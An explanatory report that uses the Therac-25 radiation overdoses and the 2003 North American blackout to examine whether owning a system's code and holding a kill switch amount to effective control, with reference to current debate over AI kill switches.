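# When owning the code and holding a kill switch did not stop runaway software

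## Code access, kill switches and control: what the words mean

Most software belongs to an organisation whose staff can read it, change it and turn it off. Such software has still done serious harm in a number of well-documented incidents, from a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s to cloud outages in 2025 and faults in artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in public use. Engineers have long studied these failures as a reliability problem. The failures now also matter to the debate about AI, because people often cite an owner's power to read, change and turn off a system as a reason not to worry about AI.

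### The argument from ownership to control

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) offers the reassurance that AI is mathematics and code running on computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". Others point to an off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them". *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) opens with the common thought that an AI is a computer system people designed, so "can't we just turn it off?" Even campaigners who fear AI link the switch to control. Anthony Aguirre, in a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Trump's support for an AI kill switch*, wants a robust off-switch "to ensure humans never lose control".

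Spelled out, the reassurance runs roughly like this:

1. The owners can read the system, and they can switch it off.
2. What the owners can read, they can repair.
3. What the owners can repair or stop is under their control.
4. So the system is under their control.

The argument that owners can repair software they can read, and therefore control it, works only if "can repair" means the same thing in both steps. An owner who will have a program fixed by next week can repair it in the ordinary sense, but whether the owner controls it depends on what the program does until then. If "can repair" means "can repair before the damage is done", it is fair to infer control from repair, but the claim that readable software is repairable needs evidence, since a fault may take longer to find than the harm takes to happen. If it means "can repair eventually", few people would deny that owners can repair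 most programs they can read, but the repair may come too late to matter.

### Four terms and a flooded cellar

Code access is the ability to read and change the instructions a program runs. Debuggability is how easily the owners can reproduce a fault, find its cause, fix it and check the fix. A kill switch is any means of halting a system or cutting it off from what it acts on, such as a button, a command or a physical disconnection. Effective control is the ability to keep a system's effects within acceptable limits in the time available, not just to explain or repair the system later.

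A homeowner might write a ten-line program to water the garden. Each night it opens a valve at 1:55 and closes it when the clock reads 2:05. The program works for months, until the night in March when American clocks jump from 2:00 to 3:00. The clock never reads 2:05 that night, so the valve stays open and ten litres of water a minute run down the steps into the cellar. Five hours later the homeowner gets up, finds the flood, and takes another five minutes to reach the stopcock.

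The homeowner wrote every line, so code access was complete. Debuggability was also excellent, because the bug takes twenty minutes to find and one changed line to fix. The stopcock was a good kill switch. But the homeowner had no effective control while asleep, and faster debugging would not have reduced the amount of water lost.

The definition of a kill switch has to be broad because the term already covers quite different things. In *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, "kill functionality" means the ability to cancel immediately any or all orders that the market has not yet executed. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, was asked whether this required a single button covering every asset class and every client. Its reply, *Kill functionality* (2017), describes the duty as the ability to pull any or all outstanding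 orders from any or all venues. Cancelling orders does not undo trades that have already gone through, as the brokerage Knight Capital found in 2012.

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep several separate powers: to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have officials consider gentler measures, such as slowing the system or moving its work to an earlier version. In November, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reported that safety advocates were still pressing the next Congress to take up the bill.

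Having a switch is also different from being able to use it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a hypothetical engineer trying to shut down GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The engineer would have had to turn off ChatGPT and then several separate interfaces through which other companies' programs reached the same model. Using a switch can also do too much harm. Conscious Entities' *The kill switch* (2016) describes an imagined automated factory that has become like air traffic control, where any halt is itself a catastrophe.

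### Five moments and a rough formula

Five moments are enough to time an incident: the fault begins to act, someone notices, someone understands, someone stops it, and the harm ends. The first moment may come years after a programmer wrote the fault. The moments can also come in a different order, as they did in the cellar.

| Moment | In the cellar |
|---|---|
| The fault begins | 3:05, when the valve should have closed |
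| Someone notices | 8:05 |
| Someone stops it | 8:10, at the stopcock |
| Someone understands | 8:30, at the computer |
| The harm ends | 8:10, counted in litres; some days later, counted in damp |

To a first approximation, harm equals the rate of harm multiplied by the total delay:

harm ≈ rate × (time to notice + time to stop + time for the effects to die away)

In the cellar, that is 10 litres a minute for 305 minutes, or 3,050 litres. The time people spend working out what is wrong with the system counts only if they cannot or will not stop it until they know.

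Google's engineers reason similarly about outages. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, treats the damage as a falling line, which people can shorten by detecting or acting sooner, or flatten so that each minute does less damage. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping large services running.) O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* ranks time to detect as the most important measure for any incident that needs a person to act, since nobody can start recovering from a problem that nobody knows about. The homeowner was unaware of the problem for 300 of the 305 minutes.

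For some systems, "the time available" can be calculated. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on how Google plans for failure, gives the example of a service that must be up 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Failures in other services it depends on use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for its own faults. The engineers expect four outages a year, one affecting the whole service and three each affecting a fifth of it, which add up to 1.6 full outages. Dividing 27 by 1.6 gives about 17 minutes for each full outage. Monitoring takes two of those minutes to raise the alarm, and the engineer on call has five to start work. That leaves ten minutes for a remedy, which is not long to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a correction and test it.

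The formula is crude because the rate of harm rarely holds steady. Kitchen Soap's *Availability nuance as a service* (2013) calls a similar formula "an unnecessarily blunt measure". That formula estimates lost revenue by multiplying a company's average hourly income by the share of business affected and the hours of outage. When the rate of harm varies, the total is the integral of the rate over the incident, ∫ r(t) dt, and multiplying rate by duration works only if the rate is an average. Some harms, especially death, do not accumulate by the minute. The formula is still good for showing which delay caused the damage in a particular case. Averages across cases are much less useful. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to argue that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions, so it makes more sense to time each incident separately.

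### Stopping comes first, repair comes later

A person can stop a system without knowing what is wrong with it, but reliably repairing it requires that knowledge. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) bases an approach to outages on this difference. A generic mitigation is an action that helps in many kinds of outage and does not require the responder to understand the current one, such as moving traffic away from a broken copy of a service. Mace recommends preparing such actions in advance because nobody knows how to make diagnosis much faster, and if engineers could find problems easily, they would mostly not have caused them. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises new staff to ignore the instinct to hunt for the root cause in a major outage and first get the system working as well as it can, much as a pilot in trouble flies the airplane before diagnosing it. Code access therefore helps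 less in an emergency than it seems to, because it is useful for the repair, which can wait.

The same engineers admit that the advice has limits. Some diagnosis has to come first. Mace describes a team that moves traffic off one copy of a service because a new release broke it, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next copy receives the same release. A badly chosen remedy can also do damage. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016 during which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load and set off a cascading failure.

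The most common remedy is a rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier version. Mace warns that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and find out during an outage that they don't. A rollback also works only if the earlier version was sound. It would not have helped the homeowner, whose program had contained the same mistake from the first day. That mistake was a latent fault, a defect that remains in working software until a particular input or event triggers it. Walcer and colleagues give a real example from March 2020, when a shift in traffic triggered an undiscovered bug in a networking device. Google used the same model and version of the device across its network, and a large regional outage followed.

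A race condition is harder to catch because it appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order or timing, as when the homeowner's phone sends "open" to the valve at the same instant that the program sends "close". The owner may run the program a thousand times and never see the fault. *Effective Troubleshooting* says that engineers may have to settle for suggestive evidence in such cases, and that the test itself can change the odds. For instance, letting a process use more processors can make a collision more likely. Being able to read the code helps least with repairing this kind of fault, because each line may look fine.

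Two kinds of safeguard work without anyone understanding the fault. An interlock physically or logically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, such as the one that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. An automatic limit is a check outside the faulty component that halts it at a preset threshold without waiting for a person. If the cellar has a floor of twenty square metres and a float switch cuts the water at a depth of one centimetre, the flood stops at 200 litres, after twenty minutes, while the homeowner is still asleep and the bug is still in the program. Google's planners also favour automation because it does not wait for a person. *The Calculus of Service Availability* notes that by the time someone comes online to switch a service to its backup, the service has probably used up its allowed downtime.

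### How a learned model differs

In the examples so far, a person wrote the rules the software follows. A chatbot such as ChatGPT instead runs on a learned model, an AI system whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Programmers write code for it too, but that code mostly does arithmetic. It turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights, of which there are often billions, and turns the result back into text. In training, a computer compares the model's output on a great many examples with the output its developers want, and adjusts the weights a little each time to narrow the gap. The homeowner could point to the line containing "2:05", but the owner of a learned model can read and change every weight and still find no line that corresponds to, say, a habit of flattering users. Repair usually means training the model further, rewriting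 the standing instructions that accompany each request, or going back to earlier weights, and then testing for other changes. Interpretability, research that tries to explain a learned model's behaviour from its internal workings, may in time make the weights more readable, and some writers already hold that open access to them makes AI easy to control.

### Which incidents count

This report includes an incident if investigators, regulators or the owners left a detailed account of it, the people responsible for the software could read and change it, they had or found some way to stop it, and serious harm followed anyway. This selection favours failures, because there is seldom an inquiry when a switch works in the first minute. Walcer and colleagues mention one near miss of that sort, in which a Google engineer submitted a bad change, realised the mistake and unplugged their own desktop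 computer before the change could spread. One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that ownership and an off switch guarantee control, but incidents selected this way can't show how often owners lose control.

The cases also fit the description "runaway software with a kill switch" to different degrees. In some, people used the switch and the harm continued. In others, a switch existed but nobody used it, or no switch was ready and the staff improvised, less successfully than the engineer at the desktop. Not every program ran away in the usual sense. The alarm system in the 2003 North American blackout did harm because it stopped working, so a kill switch would not have helped.

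## Therac-25, 1985–1987: radiation overdoses that the maker could not reproduce

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), owned by the Canadian government, held the source code and could change it at will. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, assembled from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files because there was never an official inquiry. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) adds interviews with the hospitals' physicists. Rose also reports that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, and that AECL called the 1993 article inaccurate in places but would not say where.

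### Two beams and a turntable

The machine accelerated electrons. For a tumour near the skin, it fired them straight at the patient. For a deeper tumour, it fired them at a target that converted them into X-rays. X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger because the beam flattener, a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays, absorbed much of the beam.

Each mode therefore needed different equipment in the beam's path, and a turntable swung that equipment into place. In electron mode, the turntable held magnets that spread the beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, it held the target and the flattener. A third position, called "field-light", used a mirror and an ordinary lamp to line up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to come on there. The main danger was that the machine would fire its X-ray current with the turntable in either of the other two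 positions, which would release a narrow and extremely strong beam of electrons.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had guarded against this with independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam and mechanical interlocks that enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for most of these protections and left out much of the hardware. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors, yet it assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

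### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Doses at the time were measured in rads. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 500 rads over the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The overdoses fell on small areas, which is why some patients survived.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose, in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
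| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, possibly twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure; much less than the 1987 dose | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysed; died of complications five months later |
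| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications |

These figures are rough. When clinics later simulated the faults, their measurements varied enormously, partly because the software started the beam at different pulse rates on different machines.

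### Malfunction 54

The patient at Tyler on 21 March 1986 was due to receive 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The screen showed that the settings matched and the beam was ready, so she pressed "B" for "beam on". The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause".

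A sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital's manuals did not explain it. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, which made them read low, so the console showed only 6 units delivered of the 202 the operator had requested, suggesting an underdose. She pressed "P", for "proceed", and the machine fired again.

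The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second beam hit him. The operator could not see or hear this, because the room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

The operator's decision to press the key was understandable. The Therac-25 paused often. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days, each cleared with one keystroke. The operator also testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible because there were "so many safety mechanisms".

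The treatment room had emergency switches, and the machine had an automatic shutoff. The shutoff worked, but it required three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. If the beam delivered 16,500 to 25,000 rads in that time, it passed the prescribed 180 rads in about three thousandths of a second. That is too fast for anyone to press a switch, and people outside the room had no reason to press one.

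At Hamilton, and at Yakima in 1987, the machine ran for about five seconds before it shut down. That is long enough for an alert person to act, but both times the console indicated that the patient had received no dose. A permanent shutdown would have helped more than a faster operator. At Hamilton the operator pressed "P" four times after the first attempt, and the machine may have fired again each time. A medical physicist's account, *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), also lists the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently among the causes.

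### What AECL did with its code

Stopping the beam could not save a patient it had already hit. Taking the machines out of use would have protected later patients, but someone first had to believe the machine was at fault. Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, was the first to raise the possibility. He phoned AECL in June 1985 to ask whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. The company's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. About two weeks after the accident, Still saw a burn on the patient's back that matched the one on her chest. She sued AECL that autumn, but the company still did not investigate.

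After the Hamilton overdose, AECL sent an engineer but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three small switches that told the computer where the turntable was, because a single false signal could make the position ambiguous. The company redesigned the switch system to tolerate one bad switch and added a software check on the turntable's movement. It then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the failure rate of the switch, in which case it did not account for software.

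In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended adding a potentiometer, a sensor that would verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator made a similar request in November. It also asked that dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that an operator could not resume it by pressing "P". AECL did not install an independent interlock at that stage. It kept the "P" option but cut the number of retries from five to three.

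In December 1985 a patient at the next hospital, in Yakima, developed a striped burn. The staff did not suspect the machine because AECL's letter had claimed that it was now safer. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but the wires did not match. In February 1986 AECL wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

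The first overdose at Tyler came a month later. Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL's staff also told him they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm looked for one and found nothing. The hospital returned the machine to use on 7 April. Four days later it fatally overdosed another patient, with the same operator at the console and the same message on the screen.

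### How Tyler found the fault

This time Hager took the machine out of service at once and questioned the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. According to Rose, the two stayed after everyone else had left for the weekend and spent hours repeatedly entering the prescription and changing "x" to "e" until Malfunction 54 appeared. The error depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer phoned to say he could not reproduce the error, and he managed it only after Hager told him to type faster.

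AECL had the code and Hager did not. The company later refused when users asked to see it. Hager succeeded because he had a witness to the exact keystrokes, and the code was useful only afterwards, in explaining what he had found. The fault was a race condition, and it worked like this:

1. The operator enters a prescription with "x" by mistake and moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program marks data entry as complete.
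2. One part of the program looks up the settings for an X-ray beam and begins setting the machine's bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds the program should keep checking for edits. It checks only while a certain marker is on, however, and it switches the marker off after the first of several short waits.
4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds are up. Another part of the program reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
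5. The magnets finish. The program sees that data entry is complete and goes ahead without looking at the mode again.

The beam now had X-ray settings, the turntable was in the electron position, and the screen showed the electron treatment the operator wanted. The program did not check that the beam settings matched the turntable position. Operators with long experience could type fast enough to cause the problem, but a new operator or an engineer testing the machine carefully would rarely have done so.

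AECL made two small changes to correct the software. It moved the instruction that switched off the marker so that it ran after all the magnets had finished, and it added a second check of the cursor's position. In a letter, AECL told hospitals to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch underneath until they received the new software. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and demanded a new one.

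### A counter that wrapped to zero

AECL submitted a plan of permanent corrections in June 1986, and the FDA kept sending it back for more detail. None of the changes had reached Yakima by 17 January 1987, when a patient there was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line him up, then used the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. The beam came on with the turntable still in the field-light position.

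During set-up, the program ran a test routine several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready. Each run added one to a counter, and another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 gave zero. As a result, the program skipped the turntable check on every 256th run. The patient received an overdose because the operator gave the "set" command just as the counter returned to zero.

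The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If the test routine ran each time, the counter reached zero about every 26 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. An operator acting at a random moment would then catch the counter at zero about once in 256 tries, and a tester who tried a hundred times would have roughly a two-in-three chance of never seeing the fault. AECL's investigators could not reproduce this fault either. They spent a week on the hardware before they found the error in the code. AECL then fixed it by setting the counter to a fixed number each time instead of adding to it.

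Rose attributes the Hamilton overdose and both Yakima overdoses to this counter. Leveson and Turner are rightly more cautious, because the machine kept no record that could establish what happened in the three accidents of 1985. But Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the counter probably caused the Hamilton overdose. If so, AECL had repaired a switch and left the real fault in place for another eighteen months.

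### Was it just bad engineering?

Much of the failure was due to carelessness. A single programmer wrote the software over several years and left very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the program for 2,700 hours, then conceded under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. A professor at the University of Toronto told Rose that his undergraduates learn to watch for mistakes like the one in the counter. A more careful company would probably have shipped fewer bugs and would surely have taken Still's phone call more seriously, so the case is not evidence that careful owners lose control too.

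The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, contained the same editing bug that killed two people in Tyler, but its independent circuits kept the beam from coming on. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week. He traced the problem to the odd ways beginners edited the settings. Leveson makes the comparison between the two machines central to her retrospective, *The Therac-25* (2017), where she argues that nobody can judge software safe or unsafe apart from the equipment it controls.

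Leveson and Turner also warn against treating each bug as the cause of the accidents and assuming that fixing it will prevent more, since "there is always another software bug". AECL's switch repair after Hamilton did not prevent the overdose at Yakima three months later, and its correction for the editing fault would not by itself have fixed the counter. By February 1987 the FDA knew of two further defects. One could turn the beam on when an operator pressed certain editing keys, and the other replaced very low doses with a stored value without telling the operator.

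More testing might not have helped much. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), the program had run tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and standard tests would most likely have missed the known errors. Reading the code also had limits. An outside consultant, whom AECL eventually hired to inspect the most dangerous parts, found no path to a wrong result in the sections that spread the beam and selected its energy, but could not express much confidence in them because the code was so complicated and time was short. AECL added interlocks there that did not depend on the computer.

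Leaving out the interlocks was bad engineering. It meant that AECL had no barrier between the software and the patient, and neither more access to the code nor faster debugging would have provided one.

### What changed on the machine

In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. This first general halt came twenty months after the first overdose and lasted until August. The effect on patients helps explain the delay. Gordon Symonds, a physicist with the Canadian regulator, told Rose that an order not to use the machine meant telling a patient "you can't have your treatment". GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a review by the US Congress's audit office, lists the recall in the FDA's most serious class and gives the cause as two software defects.

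By then the physicists had less faith in software repairs, and at a meeting in Toronto in March 1987 they insisted on a hardware fix regardless of how AECL changed the program. Before treating anyone with its machine, one Toronto hospital had already installed its own device to measure each pulse of the beam and cut off an excessive dose.

AECL's final plan, in July 1987, corrected both known faults and made twenty-three other changes to the software. It also added the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier, and an interlock to make sure the target and flattener were in place before an X-ray treatment. Any dose-related interruption would end the treatment, and the operator would have to enter every setting again. The most important addition was an automatic limit, a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive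 pulse. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose if they had been installed during the nine months between.

Yakima's physicist, David Judd, tested the new protection that autumn. He and an AECL representative fired the beam into plastic on the treatment table and tried to cause an accident. They disconnected the safety devices one at a time, switched the "cursor up" key back on and reloaded the old, faulty software. The pulse monitor still shut the machine down. When Rose wrote in 1994, the modified machines had run without another accident. The staff in Tyler had refused to use theirs again, and the hospital sent it back for a refund.

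## The 2003 North American blackout: an alarm system that failed silently

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three major power lines in 36 minutes before its operators began to understand what was happening. The program that should have alerted them had stalled. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the fullest account, based on an inquiry that the two governments ordered the day after the blackout.

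Unlike the Therac-25's software, the alarm program controlled nothing dangerous, and it did its damage by going quiet.

### What a control room does

In 2003 nobody could store electricity cheaply in large quantities, so power stations had to generate it at the moment customers used it. Operators in a control room kept generation and demand in balance and made sure that no line carried too much. Electricity spreads over every path open to it, so operators could not send it down a chosen line. When a line drops out, the power it was carrying moves at once to the remaining lines.

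Suppose four identical lines feed a city, each carrying 60% of its safe load. If one fails, the other three carry 80% each. No line is overloaded and no customer notices, but a second failure would leave two lines carrying 120% each. The industry's rules therefore required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After any such loss they had 30 minutes to restore that margin, which they could do only if they knew about the loss.

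Heavy loads also heat a line, and the hot metal expands and sags. If the line sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground and a relay, a device that detects faults, disconnects the line. Engineers call this a trip. The load then shifts again to the remaining lines, which get hotter.

No operator can follow thousands of readings at once, so the computers sound an alarm and change a symbol on the screen when a line trips or a reading passes its limit. Many control rooms had a large wall map of the network, where operators might have noticed a lost line, but FirstEnergy's did not. Its operators assumed that nothing was wrong because there were no alarms.

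### How the alarms failed

FirstEnergy ran its control room on the XA/21, an energy management system from General Electric that it had installed in 1995. Shortly after 14:14, the program that processed alarms got stuck on one event. It did not finish processing the event or report an error, and new events piled up behind it.

| Time | Computers | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | |
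| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | |
| 15:05 | | Harding–Chamberlin trips at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | Staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32 | | Hanna–Juniper trips at 88% |
| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton trips at 93% |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarms | |
| 16:06 | | Sammis–Star trips and the cascade begins |
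| 16:13 | | More than 500 generating units are off |

The backup server was there in case a machine broke down. When the main server failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved its programs to the backup, as designed. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed thirteen minutes later. Switching machines didn't help because the fault was in the program.

Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who worked on the servers without telling the operators. At 15:08 they completed a "warm reboot", which restarts one computer and leaves the rest of the system running. The start-up diagnostics confirmed that every expected program was running, including the alarm program, but that program was stuck in an endless loop. Nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving alarms again.

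The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set the grid's rules, found that a full test after the restart would have exposed the fault by 15:08, three minutes after the first line tripped and almost an hour before the cascade. NERC also noted that nothing in the system checked whether the alarm program was still working, so the computer staff could learn from pager messages that servers had failed, but not that the alarms had already stopped. One sign of the failure was visible without diagnostics, because no alarms printed that afternoon in the time it took the operators to become suspicious, when scores of routine ones would have printed on a typical day.

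One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or added it later.

### What the operators heard by telephone

Most of the XA/21 was still working. It kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies, which repeatedly phoned the operators. The operators could have checked the lines by hand, screen by screen, if they had known they needed to.

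At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, called FirstEnergy about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the operator replied that without any alarms there seemed to be no problem. AEP's staff then began to wonder whether their reading was a fluke.

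From 15:35 the calls came more often. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant, on FirstEnergy's network, reported a spike at the plant's main transformer and said, "I know something ain't right". One of FirstEnergy's operators thought it must be "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew had seen the Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree, but the report that reached the control room at 15:45 named a different line, which the screens correctly showed was carrying power.

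When callers contradicted the broken alarm system, the operators trusted the alarm system. Their screens looked normal, which gave them a reason to doubt the callers. If the screens had gone dead, the operators would have turned to the telephone for information.

### Why they refused a full restart

At 15:41 the lights flickered in FirstEnergy's control centre as the building lost grid power and switched to its emergency supply. A minute later an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". FirstEnergy says this was the first the computer staff had heard of any trouble with the alarms.

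The staff discussed a "cold reboot" with the control room. This meant shutting down every computer in the system and starting them all again, which they rarely did. They decided against it because the operators thought the grid was precarious, nobody was sure how long the restart would take, and the operators would see even less until it finished.

Deciding against a cold reboot was reasonable given what they knew. Three major lines were out and, as it turned out, 24 minutes remained. A cold reboot would have been much less risky an hour earlier, when the grid was still within its limits, but nobody yet knew the alarms had failed. The computer staff tried more warm reboots instead, which took both servers down from 15:46 to 15:59. During that time, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds may have taken as long as 59 seconds.

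FirstEnergy finally did the cold reboot early the next morning, and the alarms came back. Finding the bug took about eight more weeks. FirstEnergy could restore the alarms without reading the code, but only once someone noticed that they had stopped.

### The real emergency stop

The kill switch that mattered was load shedding on the grid itself, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the remaining lines can carry power to the rest.

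According to the Task Force's modelling, the blackout could have stayed local if FirstEnergy had cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57. That is slightly more than the Perry nuclear plant produced, and about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area that the blackout eventually hit. The investigators also modelled smaller cuts, of 500 and 1,000 megawatts, before 15:41. These might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but the results suggest that a cut at that stage would have kept Sammis–Star in service.

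After the Sammis–Star power line tripped at 16:05:57, no cut in load would have been enough to stop the blackout from spreading. The line was the last major route into the area from the south-east, and its load moved to lines that could not carry it. Within about seven minutes, the failures had spread across much of the north-east.

Multiplying the rate of harm by the delay describes this blackout poorly. Few people outside the Akron area lost power before 16:06, and then tens of millions did. The delay used up the time in which a small power cut would still have worked. That time lasted almost exactly an hour from the first trip, and for 36 minutes of it the operators had no clear idea that their own network was failing.

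They still had 24 minutes after that, but nobody shed any load. At 15:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency. At 15:56 PJM, the organisation that oversaw AEP's part of the grid, called to warn that Sammis–Star was overloaded. FirstEnergy could not confirm it, and its staff thought AEP "must have lost some major stuff". FirstEnergy's staff had learned the job on ordinary days, had never practised on a simulator, and had never been through a major disturbance.

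They also probably could not have cut 1,500 megawatts quickly. FirstEnergy's plans were for a shortage of generation, in which customers take turns going without power. Carrying them out largely meant sending people to operate switches by hand, since few worked by remote control. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, Allison Silverstein, an adviser at the federal energy regulator, says that with such a cut "it would have been a local Ohio problem". The modelling supports her claim about how the cut would have affected the grid, but it does not show that FirstEnergy could have cut that much power in the time it had.

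The Task Force also warned that operators may hesitate to cut off customers for fear of lawsuits or retaliation, and it asked legislators to protect those who follow approved guidelines. It offered no evidence that this fear influenced anyone at FirstEnergy that afternoon.

AEP could see part of the danger but chose the wrong remedy. At 15:35 it asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power sales through the area. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the Star–South Canton line tripped in less than ten. The cut would have helped little anyway, because most of the power on that line was going to local customers, whose demand only FirstEnergy could reduce.

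### Automatic protection on both sides

FirstEnergy had no automatic system for shedding load when voltage fell. It did have relays to protect individual lines, and one of them started the cascade when it disconnected the Sammis–Star line. The line had not touched anything, but its current was so high and its voltage so low that the relay could not distinguish the overload from a distant short circuit, and it tripped as designed. Similar relays then disconnected line after line across Ohio and Michigan, which made the blackout spread faster.

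Automatic load shedding also helped contain the failure further east. With enough local generation, it kept most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces supplied. An automatic limit protects what its designers meant it to protect, so the relay on the Sammis–Star line protected that line when the grid needed a limit that would protect the whole region.

### Eight weeks for one bug

FirstEnergy ran the XA/21, but GE had written it and was best placed to read and change its code. The utility's computer staff could restart the system and install updates, but they did not recognise this failure or know how to fix it. The two companies did not agree on a cold reboot as the fix until a support call late on 14 August, after the blackout.

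The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* describes the search for the cause. About half a dozen people at GE Energy worked on it with the utility and outside consultants. At first they could not rule out the Blaster worm, which had begun spreading three days before the blackout, even though it attacked Windows and the XA/21 ran on a different operating system. They went through about a million lines of code in the alarm program alone, and after roughly eight weeks they found a race condition.

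A coding error let two processes write to the same shared data at once if they reached it within the same few milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into its endless loop. To reproduce the fault, GE's engineers fed alarms to the program and added delays to its code. The delays made a collision far more likely by lengthening the normally very brief period in which one could happen. Timing had also mattered in reproducing the Therac-25's race condition at Tyler, where Fritz Hager had to type faster to trigger it.

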